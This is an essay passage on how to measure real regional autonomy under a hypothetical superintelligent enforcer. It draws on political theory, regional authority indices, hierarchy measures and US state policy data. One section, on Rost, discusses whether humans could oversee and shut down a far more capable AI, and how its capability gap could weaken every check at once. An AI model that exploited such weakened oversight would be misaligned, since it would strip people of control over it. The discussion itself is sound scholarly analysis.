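Different changes would reveal these motives. A region that was only short of money would build roads if it received a grant, and one that was only afraid would build them if it received a credible guarantee against reprisals. A region that was both poor and afraid would need both, and neither would persuade a contented region to build. The number of unused options is much weaker evidence, because people leave most of their options unused even in very free societies. Unused options are more suspicious if they are mostly those that people think the enforcer dislikes, and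 neither cost nor taste explains the pattern.

A guarantee against reprisals would not reveal every kind of interference. Foster imagines a graduate, Jill, who wanted to be a civil engineer but becomes a teacher. An employment register would record her as a teacher in all three versions of the story. In the first, her society has removed engineering from the careers open to women. In the second, her village presses her to adopt the preferences of a local chieftain. In the third, an official makes the choice for her.

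Freedom rankings based on preferences have particular trouble when what people want is changed. In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella (2023) gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer but comes to prefer farming after a new government closes the medical schools. One ranking she discusses pools the options from two menus, picks out the person's favourites and counts how many each menu contains. By Bob's old preferences, the earlier menu has one favourite and the later menu has none. By his new preferences, both menus contain his favourite, farming, so he appears to have lost no freedom.

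Other scholars have tried to avoid this problem by using the preferences a person could reasonably hold, but Costella points out that people disagree about what is reasonable. Using preferences that follow from a person's deeper values requires information that even that person may not have. She argues instead that rejected options matter because people express their values by turning them down. A man who becomes a farmer when he could have been a doctor shows something about what he cares for, and Bob can no longer do that. This explains well why the closed option still matters, but a researcher would also need to know that it was once open. If the enforcer had closed it before anyone thought of it, the record might contain no trace of the loss.

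### Power that the holder never uses

In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) define a person's menu as the outcomes she could bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. A voter's menu is {Yes, No} if her vote decides the result and a single outcome if it doesn't. On this definition, the slave of a benevolent master may be very well off without having any power.

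They also prove that this cannot hold for every set of preferences. Their result covers procedures in which reporting preferences honestly is always the best strategy and any outcome might be someone's favourite. Among these, one procedure always gives a person at least as large a menu as another if and only if it always leaves her at least as well off, whatever she and everyone else want. A region that is happy with an imposed policy of 4 would therefore lose out if it came to want 9. However, the proof assumes honest reports, which a region that fears reprisals will not give.

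Suppose the enforcer gives each region whatever policy it asks for. The region then has the largest possible menu of policies, but only because the enforcer chooses to be generous. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say the region is still unfree. In his view, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarizes it, freedom is the absence of any agent's capacity to interfere arbitrarily, whether or not the agent uses it. Pettit calls being subject to such a capacity "domination". State coercion avoids domination only when citizens share equally in controlling those who govern them.

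Pettit's best argument builds on Isaiah Berlin's claim that a prisoner does not become free by ceasing to want to leave. Pettit adds that the prisoner does not become free by charming the jailer into unlocking the door either, because he still depends on the jailer's mood. Flattery helps him live with that dependence but does not end it, so on Pettit's view freedom requires more than unobstructed options.

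Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer replied to Pettit in separate 2008 essays. On their view, a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions she could perform, and it falls only with the probability that someone would prevent them. If a region has to flatter the enforcer before it may build, it cannot both build and refuse to flatter. Carter and Kramer can therefore count the loss that worries Pettit without treating unused power as a loss in itself. If a powerful agent would almost certainly never interfere, they see almost no reduction in freedom.

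Suppose a region has two possible actions, criticizing the enforcer and building new housing. It could do neither, only criticize, only build, or do both. The enforcer never blocks the first three combinations, but has probability p of stopping the region from building after it has criticized the enforcer. The expected number of open combinations is then 3 + (1 − p). This simplifies Carter and Kramer's measure by giving every combination equal weight.

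| Arrangement | p | Expected open combinations | Does Pettit see domination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0 | 4 | No |
| Enforcer under the regions' shared control, which sometimes errs | 0.1 | 3.9 | No |
| Uncontrolled enforcer that tolerates criticism | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Uncontrolled enforcer that resents criticism | 0.8 | 3.2 | Yes |

The two views disagree most about the second and third arrangements. Carter and Kramer would rate the uncontrolled but tolerant enforcer slightly better, and Pettit would rate it much worse. By Carter and Kramer's measure, the region in the last row also loses freedom even if it always builds and never criticizes, so that the enforcer never has to act. But a researcher would have to estimate p for something nobody has tried.

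Neither view quite matches substantive autonomy, because both leave out what people believe. Regions under the tolerant enforcer may keep quiet if they wrongly believe p is 0.8, even though all four combinations are open. If they correctly believe p is zero, they may speak and build as they like, but Pettit would still call the authority dominating. Unfreedom in his sense need not affect conduct, so none of the three signs would be certain to reveal it. Researchers would have to look at who can change the mandate or remove the enforcer.

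### Frankfurt's intervener

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes an intervener, Black, who resembles the enforcer. Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide to do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt concludes that he is responsible for his act because Black had no part in bringing it about.

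A region may choose a policy of 5 for its own reasons even though the enforcer would have stopped any other choice. Measured by its open options, the region has almost no freedom, and Pettit would call it dominated. Frankfurt's argument doesn't contradict this, because it concerns responsibility, but it shows that an agent with only one option can still choose it for its own reasons. The region's policy is the same as it would be without the enforcer, so its displacement is zero. It still lacks part of substantive autonomy, because it could not have acted on a different goal.

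The example is a problem for the test that Caughey and colleagues proposed, in which an actor's goals are its own if its process could have led to a different result. With Black watching, Jones's deliberation could not have ended differently, though nothing interfered with it. A better test is where the process would have led without the intervener.

Unlike Jones, who knows nothing about Black, the regions know about the enforcer. Frankfurt also considered a man who decides to do something and is then ordered, under threat, to do it. He may act from fear, or he may ignore the threat and act on his earlier decision. He does the same thing either way, but evidence of what he had decided before the threat would help show why he did it. For the regions, the equivalent evidence would be plans they had made before the enforcer existed, which will become less useful as they go out of date.

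Critics of Frankfurt ask how Black can know what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, anyone who thinks responsibility requires an open future will deny that Jones was responsible. If the sign can be wrong, Jones had an alternative. Even with a reliable sign, Jones could have shown the opposite one, which John Martin Fischer called a "flicker of freedom". In a region, the flicker might be a draft law or the start of a campaign that the enforcer would have stopped. Researchers could look for such beginnings, but an enforcer that predicts people well might act before anyone writes a draft.

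### Rules that people can plan around

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* (2009) considers an intervener who leaves people's choices alone but changes their results. In his example, an AI acts to ensure that someone has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. The AI would have given her the full million if she had done nothing, even though she seems to have earned 99.975 percent of the money herself. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does and lets her keep what she earns on top.

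| She earns | Total when the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Total when the AI gives a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

The flat gift is much larger, but it leaves her more control over her future, because every dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total. Under the top-up, her earnings don't change her total unless they exceed a million. If she earns $1,200,000, the AI gives her nothing and she looks completely independent, although she was never at risk of ending up with less than a million. The size of a visible intervention is therefore a poor guide to how much control it takes away. One commenter on the essay suggested checking whether the differences between outcomes match the differences between the person's actions, and researchers could apply that test if they knew the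 enforcer's policy.

Yudkowsky's remedy is a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. He takes the idea from the legal doctrine of precedent, which lets people foresee how courts will treat their contracts. He says that people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know that gravity does not adapt itself to individuals.

Stable rules would not be enough to prevent obedience, because the actor in the tolerance model also knows exactly what the enforcer will accept and plans around it. The rules would also have to ignore the enforcer's tastes outside the mandate, and they would have to be simple. Yudkowsky admits that modern legal systems do badly on simplicity, since no one can know all the regulations.

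Knowing that rules are predictable also doesn't tell us who controls them. In an earlier post, *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that would set up better rules, fade into the background and vanish once people no longer needed it. He added that he had no right to build this preference into an AI, whose values should come from what humanity would want on reflection. The economist Robin Hanson replied that even such an abstract aim would be the designer's own, and that many people would see imposing it on the world as an act of war. Pettit could make much the same complaint about stable rules that people cannot change. The enforcer would still hold power over them unless it actually vanished.

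### When overseers cannot judge

Rost asks whether people could control such an authority. The authority Rost describes is much like the enforcer, except that people can override or dissolve it and must periodically reauthorize it. Rost assumes that it at least tries to carry out its mandate.

Rost concludes that this authority fails four of six requirements for legitimate government, including non-domination, for structural reasons. Institutions such as the European Commission also have power over others, but national experts, courts and parliaments can examine what the Commission does and sometimes reverse it. If an AI is far more capable than everyone who oversees it, their right to override it may be only nominal. Reforming the institution would not remove the domination, because the domination comes from the gap in capability.

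This argument moves too quickly from superior capability to lack of control, since a patient can dismiss a surgeon who knows far more than she does. Rost thinks technical progress might solve the problem of building an AI that reliably accepts correction and shutdown. If it did, people would have a real power to stop the enforcer, and it is not obvious why non-domination should still fail. Rost's best answer is that people also need to recognize when interference is arbitrary, because an off switch gives them limited control if they cannot tell when they should use it.

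Rost also considers the objection that the standards assume overseers can understand those who govern, so a superintelligence must fail them by definition. Rost replies that the same framework gives varied results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely pass on accountability. This shows that not every institution fails, but not that an authority so far beyond human understanding could pass. Rost concedes that a more permissive theory might rely on outcomes, or on structural limits that hold however capable the AI is.

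Rost's argument that checks weaken together is more useful for measurement. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leaders. Rost argues that a much more capable AI would weaken all these checks at once, because each depends on overseers who can independently judge the AI's performance. The argument is theoretical, and Rost does not measure how strongly the failures would be correlated.

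If three independent checks each miss an abuse 20 percent of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. If they always fail together, all three will miss it 20 percent of the time. A favourable court ruling, audit and parliamentary review would then be little more than one piece of evidence, especially if all three relied on analysis the enforcer supplied.

Periodic reauthorization could avoid part of this problem if the enforcer's powers lapsed unless people voted to renew them. Nobody would need to prove an abuse to end those powers. Voters would still have to judge whether renewal was wise, and the enforcer would have to accept the result.

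## Coded indices of legal and institutional authority

Law partly determines whether a region may make a decision and who may overrule it. Political scientists have tried to measure this legal authority across large numbers of regions by reading constitutions, statutes and decrees and giving each region points for the powers they find there.

The Regional Authority Index is one of the most detailed of these projects. Hooghe, Marks and Schakel published the first version in *The Rise of Regional Authority* (2010), which covered 42 democracies from 1950 to 2006. The second version covered 81 countries, and *Transparency in Measurement* (2016) sets out its method. Version 3.1, described on the project's page *Regional Authority* (2021), covers 96 countries from 1950 to 2018, including China and India.

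### How a region gets its score

The index counts a government as regional if it stands between the national and local levels and belongs to a tier whose units average at least 150,000 people. Coders then score each region on self-rule, which is its authority over the people who live in it, and shared rule, which is its say in how the whole country is governed. Both have five dimensions, and a region can earn up to 18 points for self-rule and 12 for shared rule.

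As an illustration, the right-hand column of the table applies the published rules to an American state. The project's own coders may have judged some points differently.

| Dimension | Maximum | What the full score requires | A US state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-rule** | | | |
| Institutional depth | 3 | A general-purpose government whose decisions the centre cannot veto | 3 |
| Policy scope | 4 | Broad powers over domestic policy, plus authority over immigration or citizenship | 3 |
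| Fiscal autonomy | 4 | Setting the base and rate of at least one major tax | 4 |
| Borrowing autonomy | 3 | Borrowing without restrictions imposed by the centre | 3 |
| Representation | 4 | A directly elected assembly, and an executive chosen by the assembly or the voters | 4 |
| **Shared rule** | | | |
| Law making | 2 | Half a point each for four features of a national chamber that represents regions | 1.5 |
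| Executive control | 2 | Routine meetings with the centre that can make binding decisions | 0 |
| Fiscal control | 2 | A veto over how national tax revenue is distributed | 0 or 2 |
| Borrowing control | 2 | Routine negotiation, with a veto, over the rules on borrowing | 0 |
| Constitutional reform | 4 | A veto over constitutional change for regional governments or their representatives | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** | | **22.5 or 24.5** |

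The state scores very high on self-rule. It passes laws that the president cannot veto, runs schools and police, taxes and borrows on its own, and elects its own legislature and governor. It loses one point because it has no authority over immigration or citizenship.

Shared rule takes more judgment to score. The Senate represents the states and has extensive powers, but voters have elected its members since 1913, so a state doesn't get the half point for regional governments that choose their own representatives. Governors and the president have no routine forum for settling policy together. The state gets full marks for constitutional reform because three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment. Fiscal control is the hardest to score. The Senate can block any bill that distributes federal revenue, so the state earns two points if senators count as representatives of state governments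 and none if they don't.

At least three members of the research team discussed every score, and they marked the doubtful ones in published country profiles. These discussions make it impossible to calculate how often the coders would have agreed independently. *Transparency in Measurement* defends the discussions by arguing that systematic error is a greater danger here than random error.

The totals don't depend much on how the points are weighted. Reversing the weights of self-rule and shared rule leaves the ranking of countries in 2010 almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The ten dimensions also rise and fall together closely enough to suggest that they reflect one underlying quality. These are good signs, but they don't show whether autonomy is real or nominal, because ten scores taken from a constitution could agree closely even if the government ignored all of it.

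### Agreement among indices

Schakel (2008), in *Validation of the Regional Authority Index*, compared an early version of the index with seven other indices of decentralization, whose scoring methods differ a lot. Arend Lijphart placed countries on a five-step scale from unitary and centralized to federal and decentralized. Dawn Brancati gave points for subnational elections, for control of taxes, education and police, and for a veto over constitutional amendments. Schakel ran four factor analyses on different sets of countries, and in each a single factor explained at least 75 percent of the variation.

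Schakel helped to build the index he was validating, but he is open about where it differs from the others. He found thirteen large disagreements in nine countries. Several arose because most of the other indices count local government, and others came from coarse scales. For example, Daniel Treisman's index gives one point out of three if the constitution reserves any policy area to a subnational legislature. Luxembourg received that point for birth, marriage and death certificates, which put it level with Australia.

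The dispute over Poland is more relevant here. Mohammad Arzaghi and J. Vernon Henderson concluded that the central government could not suspend lower governments or override their decisions, but Schakel cites several studies that found it could. If experts can disagree about whether a veto legally exists in a well-documented European country, they will have far more trouble with an unwritten power.

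Agreement among eight indices mostly shows that their builders interpret constitutions in similar ways. It offers little protection against a misleading constitution, because all eight would tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Budgets, like laws, can be a misleading guide to autonomy, because a government that hands over money may also dictate how it is spent. In Scandinavia, local and regional governments spend as large a share of public money as their counterparts in federations do, although they largely carry out national policies. *The RAI travels to Latin America* (Niedzwiecki, Chapman Osterkatz and colleagues, 2018) reports that Uruguay's departments account for 15.4 percent of government spending and Bolivia's for 7.2 percent, yet Uruguay's have less authority over taxes.

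The political scientist Paolo Dardanelli and his co-authors score different kinds of autonomy separately. Their 2019 dataset covers six federations: Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States. In 22 policy fields, they code who makes the law and who administers it, each on a seven-point scale from wholly federal to wholly regional. They code fiscal autonomy separately, including how far federal grants come with conditions. Power mostly shifted towards the centre over the life of these federations, except in Canada.

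Scoring administration and law-making separately would be useful under an enforcer. Suppose the enforcer let every community run its own schools, hospitals and courts, but all of them followed its model codes. The communities would score high on administration and low on law-making, and an average would hide the difference. But if each community formally enacted the model code as its own law because it thought refusing would be unwise, both scores would be high.

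### Generals and governors

In Latin America, some regional governments kept their legal form while the military ran the country. The index's coders lowered a score when the regime took legal or executive steps to reduce a region's autonomy. They did not lower scores just because the regime was authoritarian, since they wanted other researchers to be able to test whether authoritarian rule reduces regional authority.

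The scores vary among dictatorships as well as between dictatorships and democracies. Argentina's military coup of 1955 left provincial institutions intact, so the provinces kept the maximum score for representation. Under the juntas of 1966 and 1976, their score fell to zero. After 1964, Brazil's generals kept elections for state assemblies but restricted political parties, and later had the assemblies choose governors from a list drawn up by the central government. The coders therefore gave Brazil's states intermediate scores. They raised these scores from 1982, when competitive elections for governors returned, three years before the country's transition to democracy.

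Niedzwiecki and colleagues compare authoritarianism to a dimmer switch because it reduces regional authority by degrees. When democracy broke down, regional representation suffered most, while the power to tax and borrow changed relatively little. A region could therefore keep most of its score for financial powers after losing control over who governed it. They suggest that authoritarian leaders may have used regional money to weaken support for the democratic opposition.

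The method works best when the centre acts openly. In 1964 alone, Brazil's military regime replaced about a quarter of the state governors. The scores reflect its power to do so, but we can't tell from them which of the remaining governors agreed with the generals and which had become careful to avoid being replaced.

The coders count some unwritten practices, provided they are routine. Argentina's constitution reserves federal intervention in a province for emergencies, but presidents used it so regularly to remove governors that the coders treated it as a limit on provincial authority. This is sensible, but it makes the score depend on how often the centre uses its power, so the score would not reflect a threat of removal that kept governors compliant without ever being carried out.

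The coding of Mexico is a better way to handle a threat. Voters had elected state governors since 1917, but the president could remove them, so the coders treated governors as partly appointed by the centre. They raised the score in 1989 because a candidate from outside the ruling party, the PRI, had won the governorship of Baja California. The equivalent under an enforcer would be a region that openly adopted a policy the enforcer was thought to dislike, and kept it.

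### Rights that nobody could use

The Soviet Union would severely test these coding rules, but the index does not cover it, and the Russian series begins in 1993. Article 72 of the 1977 Soviet constitution gave each of the fifteen union republics the right to secede freely. Each republic had an elected legislature that formed its government. The union republics supplied 480 of the 750 members of the Soviet of Nationalities, one of two equal chambers in the national legislature. Constitutional amendments needed a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

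If we apply the index's rules to the text alone, a Soviet republic scores 4 for representation, 1.5 for law making and 3 for constitutional reform, a total of 8.5 out of 10. An American state scores 9.5 on the same three dimensions.

In practice the Communist Party decided what these institutions did. Article 6 of the constitution called it the leading and guiding force of Soviet society. The Party was centralised rather than federal, so its branches in the republics answered to Moscow. It controlled nominations, and ballots usually listed one candidate. A republic could therefore exercise its right to secede only through people whose careers depended on the Party.

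*Transparency in Measurement* quotes the political scientist Jacques Bertrand, who warned that autonomy may become an "empty shell" if the centre passes contradictory laws, delays implementation or turns to repression. The index's coders therefore give no points for powers that never took effect. Peru's constitution let departments and provinces levy taxes, but the necessary legislation never followed, so those governments get no points for that power.

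That remedy would not be enough for the Soviet republics, whose legislatures existed, met and voted. The index also deliberately leaves out party politics, so that researchers can study how parties affect regional government without using a measure that already includes them. This is reasonable for most countries, but in the Soviet Union the Party was the main instrument of central control. The coders might well lower the republics' scores, as they did for Mexico's governors, but they would have to use their judgment to decide by how much.

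Unused powers are hard to score even where institutions work. The Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak can add their own sales tax without the central government's approval. The coders credited them with this power from the start, although it went unused until 2008. *Transparency in Measurement* connects the change with opposition victories in regional elections. Before then, the states' leaders may not have wanted the tax, or they may not have wanted to annoy the ruling coalition, and the score would be the same in either case.

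Under a superintelligent enforcer with a narrow mandate, every region could score close to 18 points for self-rule, whether or not anyone dared to use the powers. The shared-rule half of the index would be more informative, because it measures whether regions have a say in central decisions and can block changes to the rules. A region with 18 points for self-rule and none for shared rule would depend entirely on the enforcer's restraint, which is what Pettit means by domination. Shared rule can also exist only on paper, as it did in the Soviet of Nationalities, so researchers would still have to find out whether the regions had ever refused the enforcer anything.

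### Self-government without the name

Formal coding can also miss real autonomy. Koos and Keulman argue in *Beyond autonomous regions* (2025) that an ethnic or religious minority may govern itself through an ordinary province, provided that the province's boundaries roughly follow the area where the minority lives and its government has real power. Lists of officially autonomous territories would miss such a case. The lists are also unreliable, partly because their compilers define autonomy differently. Two of the best known differ on about 17 percent of the countries they both cover.

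Koos and Keulman laid a map of minority settlement areas over a map of the world's first-level administrative units, such as provinces, for 2021. They then measured how badly the two fitted:

incongruence = (share of units containing minorities − minorities' share of the population) / minorities' share of the population

Suppose regional minorities make up 20 percent of a country's people and live in six of its ten provinces. Incongruence is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 2. If the government redrew the boundaries so that these minorities lived in only two provinces, incongruence would fall to zero. Koos and Keulman adjusted these figures to reduce the effect of extreme values, then multiplied them by a measure of political centralization. A high result means that boundaries divide minorities and that regional governments are weak.

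Koos and Keulman found that this combined measure was associated with more conflict on seven of the ten indicators they tried. Officially declared autonomy, by contrast, tended to be associated with more turbulence. They conclude that self-government does make relations between groups more peaceful, and that the lists of autonomous territories had obscured this.

The study inferred self-government from maps and ratings and did not examine whether particular minorities governed themselves. The rating of regional governments comes from a survey of experts on how far elected regional bodies can work without interference from unelected regional bodies. An elected council could score well on that question and still follow the capital's wishes. Peace is also ambiguous evidence, because a contented minority and a frightened one may both stay quiet, and an enforcer with a mandate to prevent war would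 keep the peace in either case. The study gives good reason to look beyond declared autonomy, but it does not show which cases of undeclared autonomy are real.

### States under other states

A client state has no constitution that lists what its patron will allow, so the political scientist David Lake used indirect signs of hierarchy in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), which deals mainly with countries under American influence. He defines hierarchy as one state's authority over another, which the weaker state accepts as more or less legitimate in exchange for order and protection.

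Lake built two indices, with two indicators each. For security hierarchy, he divided the number of American troops in a country by its population and counted its independent alliances (those with states outside the American alliance network). More troops and fewer independent alliances indicate more hierarchy. For economic hierarchy, he looked at whether a country had tied its currency to the dollar and how heavily it depended on trade with the United States compared with trade with other great powers.

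He found that subordinate states spent a smaller share of their national income on defence. He argues that they spend less because they trust the dominant state to protect them. This explanation is plausible and gives the indices some support, since a state that feared its patron might arm itself if it could.

But other causes would produce the same pattern. A patron may discourage its client from arming, as the United States did in Japan, which renounced war in its 1947 constitution while under American occupation. Or a government may invite foreign troops because it already wanted to spend little on defence. We can't tell which of these happened just from the fact that a country has a small army and a large American base.

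Each indicator can also be misleading on its own. American forces have stayed at Guantánamo Bay since the Cuban revolution, despite the objections of a government that Washington plainly does not control. Canada sold most of its exports to the United States in 2003 and still refused to join the invasion of Iraq. Troops are a means of control, and trade shows dependence that the stronger side might exploit. A currency peg also creates dependence, though a government may choose one to bring down inflation. The number of independent alliances comes closer to measuring conduct, because it reflects a government's choices, but a state may have no other allies because it wants none.

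*Measuring Hierarchy* (Shea 2025) treats American economic and security hierarchy as latent variables, quantities that cannot be observed directly but can be inferred from their effects. Its Bayesian model draws on indicators including trade dependence, foreign aid, alliances and troop deployments.

A much simplified example shows the advantage of this approach. Suppose hierarchy averages 0 across countries, with a standard deviation of 1, and that each indicator equals hierarchy plus random error. Troop numbers are fairly reliable, with an error variance of 1, while trade is noisier, with a variance of 4. A country scores 2 on troops and 0 on trade. A plain average would put its hierarchy at 1. A Bayesian estimate gives more weight to the reliable indicator and also takes account of the average across all countries:

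(2 × 1 + 0 × 1/4) / (1 + 1 + 1/4) = 0.89

The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.67, which measures its uncertainty. In a full model, the researcher would estimate each indicator's reliability from the data instead of assuming it.

The calculation can't establish what the latent variable is. If troops, aid, alliances and trade all increase together, the common cause might be American control, friendship, a shared enemy or a valuable location. Shea checks his measures against existing data and against outcomes that hierarchy ought to affect, which helps to rule out a meaningless index. These checks are less useful for separating control from the other explanations, since close friends and obedient clients may both have the outcomes that a theory of hierarchy predicts.

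Lake's indices and Shea's measure capture the means of control and various kinds of dependence. They don't directly measure control in Nagel's sense, where a change in the stronger party's preferences would change what the weaker party does. Researchers can still use them to see where a great power could apply pressure and where to look for its effects. Lake's later work on indirect rule, in which a great power governs through a friendly faction, suggests that researchers may need to watch local leaders rather than foreign soldiers.

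These indices are useful for comparing human states because states differ in their exposure to force. Some countries host thousands of American troops and others host none, so researchers can ask whether the first group behaves differently. A superintelligent enforcer that could reach everyone equally would remove that variation. Every region would get the maximum score, and the index could no longer help explain why one region felt free to disagree and its neighbour did not.

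## Policy differences within federations

The fifty American states have the same formal powers, so a legal index would score them equally. Their laws still differ a great deal, which allows a test of the third sign of autonomy, the diversity of outcomes. State laws should become more alike if states avoid whatever Washington dislikes, but should differ about as much as their residents' wishes do if states choose for themselves. To apply this test, researchers need to know what people in each state want, which most measures of policy variation leave out.

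### Measuring spread

Researchers can measure differences in a single numerical policy, such as a tax rate, with the range or the standard deviation. The simplest way to compare whole bodies of law is to score each policy from 0 to 1, add the scores for policies that Americans call liberal and subtract those for conservative ones. For example, a state scores 0.6 + 1 − 1 = 0.6 if its minimum wage is 60 percent of the way from the lowest in the country to the highest, it allows medical marijuana and it requires strict voter identification. A state with the lowest minimum wage, no medical marijuana and the same voting rule scores −1, so the two are 1.6 points apart. This method is easy to understand, but it gives every policy equal weight.

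Caughey and Warshaw (2016), in *The Dynamics of State Policy Liberalism, 1936-2014*, let the data decide how much each law counts. (Devin Caughey also worked on the definition of agency autonomy.) They gathered 148 policies, including welfare benefits, gun laws, income tax rates and fireworks bans, and gave each state a liberalism score for every year. Like Shea's measure of American hierarchy, the score estimates something that nobody can observe directly. For a policy that a state either has or lacks, the model is:

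P(state has the policy) = Φ(β × liberalism − α)

Here β is how strongly the policy is associated with liberalism in general, α is how hard the policy is to adopt in that year, and Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns the result into a probability. If β and α are both 1, a state with a liberalism score of 1 has a 50 percent chance of having the policy, and a state with a score of −1 has a 2 percent chance.

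The scores agree well with six older measures, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90 in absolute value. Adding a second dimension barely improved the model's predictions, so a state's abortion law predicts its tax policy fairly well. As a group, the states adopted more liberal policies from the 1930s to the 1970s and then largely stopped. The variance across states also grew. Most states kept their relative positions, though Warshaw told MIT News that 10 to 15 had shifted dramatically. Idaho paid some of the country's most generous welfare benefits from the 1930s to the 1950s and some of the least generous by the early 2000s. Vermont began more conservative than average and ended in the most liberal quarter.

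In this model, α can change from year to year, so it can partly absorb an enforcer's push that affects all states alike. Suppose every state comes under pressure to adopt the policy, and α falls from 1 to −2. The state at 1 now has a 99.9 percent chance of having the policy and the state at −1 has an 84 percent chance, although neither state's liberalism score has moved. Caughey and Warshaw had a good reason to let α vary, since a policy's meaning can change over eight decades, and they warn that the scores are comparable over time mainly in a relative sense. When they held α constant, all the states appeared to have become much more liberal. A researcher looking for outside pressure would want results from both versions.

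The choice of policies matters too. Caughey and Warshaw searched party platforms, legal surveys and state histories for politically prominent policies, and kept those with data for at least five different years. This is sensible for American politics, but under an enforcer such a search would miss policies that no state had ever dared to propose, which might be the most revealing ones.

### Fifty states and two parties

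Another dataset covers 135 policies from 1970 to 2014 in 16 areas, such as abortion, taxes and gun control. The range of state policies widened in every area. On four overall measures, the range was at least a third larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s and 1980s, and the standard deviation was at least two-thirds larger. In 1970, state gun laws ranged from letting people carry weapons openly to requiring background checks on buyers. By 2014, the loosest states had added Stand Your Ground laws, which let people use deadly force without first retreating, and the strictest had banned assault weapons.

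Some of the growth in policy differences between US states probably reflects the federal government's weakness. From the 1930s to the 1970s, federal laws reduced these differences in many areas. Congress then became more gridlocked, and campaigners who could get nothing from it took their causes to the states. Policy can therefore vary more because the federal government can't act, even if states are no more willing to act independently than before.

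The new differences also follow party lines. Before 2000, which party ran a state had little effect on its policies. From 2000 to 2014, the effect of party control on the overall measures was at least twice as large, and it grew in 14 of the 16 areas, all except education and criminal justice. After 2000, full Republican control of a state was also associated with a rise of 0.75 percentage points in the share of people without health insurance, and full Democratic control with an equal fall.

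Policies used to spread between states that were close together or had similar populations, but now spread between states that vote alike, according to an article in the online economics magazine ProMarket that draws on more than 700 state laws. When Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, began in the 1960s, a state's voting record was unrelated to how early it joined. All but five of the first 27 states to expand the programme in 2014 had voted for Barack Obama in 2012.

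Two national party programmes can produce as much spread in a policy as fifty separate decisions, so the standard deviation doesn't show how many states decided for themselves. If 25 states follow one party and set a policy at 2, and 25 follow the other and set it at 8, the standard deviation is 3. If all fifty decide separately and their choices are evenly spaced from 0 to 10, it is 2.9. A state that follows its party is not obeying the federal government, though, and its voters may have chosen that party for good reasons.

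### Policies and the people under them

Matsusaka (2026) describes two ways to compare what legislators do with what their constituents want. Congruence depends on the distance between the two and is highest when the distance is zero. Responsiveness is the slope β in a regression of actions on wishes:

action = α + β × wish + error

Both measures work equally well for whole states. In the table, the publics of three states want policies of 2, 4 and 6.

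| Policies in force | Range | Responsiveness | Average distance from wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0, 4, 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The uniform policies in the second row and the widely spread ones in the third are equally far from what people want. The pattern in the third row could arise if each state's politicians were more extreme than its voters. In the last row, something has moved every state's policy two points above what its public wants. The range and responsiveness are the same as if every public got its way, so the shift shows up only in the distance.

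State policies respond to public opinion but are not very congruent with it. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* recounts that state policy generally follows the ideology of a state's citizens. But in 2012 the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared state policies on specific issues with what most of each state's citizens wanted, and found that the two often conflicted. They called this a democratic deficit, and it was smaller on prominent issues. Follow-up work with newer data confirms the deficit.

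Matsusaka (2024) reports that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time in several studies of this kind, including Matsusaka's own. An earlier comparison of ten issues in all fifty states found a match 59 percent of the time. Choosing policies at random on yes-or-no questions would produce a match 50 percent of the time. Individual legislators agree with the majority in their districts somewhat more often. Matsusaka studied 32 laws in nine states after citizens collected enough signatures to force public votes on repealing them. The results of those votes showed what the majority in each district thought, and 66 percent of the 4,094 votes that legislators had cast on the laws agreed with their district's majority.

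Caughey and Warshaw (2018), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, found that the liberalism of a state's public predicts future changes in its policies, especially on social issues, although policy responds gradually. Some mismatches between opinion and policy in any one year will therefore be delays.

None of this is evidence of federal pressure. A state can ignore its own majority because of a powerful industry, a badly drawn electoral map or inertia, all of which are obstacles within the state. Racial segregation laws in the South made policy more varied across the United States, and the Southern states defended them as self-government, but the governments that passed them had kept most of their Black citizens from voting. When federal law ended legal segregation, state policies varied less and millions of people became freer.

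### Local choice after Prohibition

Surveys can show what people want if they answer honestly. The history of American liquor laws suggests another method, which is to look at what people did when they were free to choose.

When national Prohibition ended in December 1933, each state became responsible for whether shops could sell spirits. Some states made one rule for the whole state. Others, 20 at first and eventually 34, let counties or towns decide. Under local choice, the share of people living in dry areas, where shops could not sell spirits, fell from 73.5 to 11.0 percent in North Carolina between 1940 and 1970 but rose from 14.6 to 39.3 percent in Arkansas.

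Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee (2002), in *Endogenous Policy Decentralization*, asked why some states allowed this and others did not. In their model, each legislator wants the rule that the deciding voter in his county prefers. He also gains a benefit, b, if the decision stays in the state capital, where the liquor trade will court him with donations. Legislators can trade votes. A state with N counties allows local choice when:

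(1/N) × (the smaller of total wet feeling and total dry feeling) ≥ b/2

A minority wins local choice when it feels strongly enough. If five counties have tastes of 3, 2, 1, −2 and −4, with positive numbers for wet and b equal to 1, the strength of feeling on each side adds up to 6. Dividing 6 by 5 gives 1.2, which is more than 0.5, so the counties decide for themselves. If the tastes are instead 3, 2, 1, 1 and −1, the smaller total is 1. Dividing that by 5 gives 0.2, which is less than 0.5, so the legislature keeps control and makes the whole state wet.

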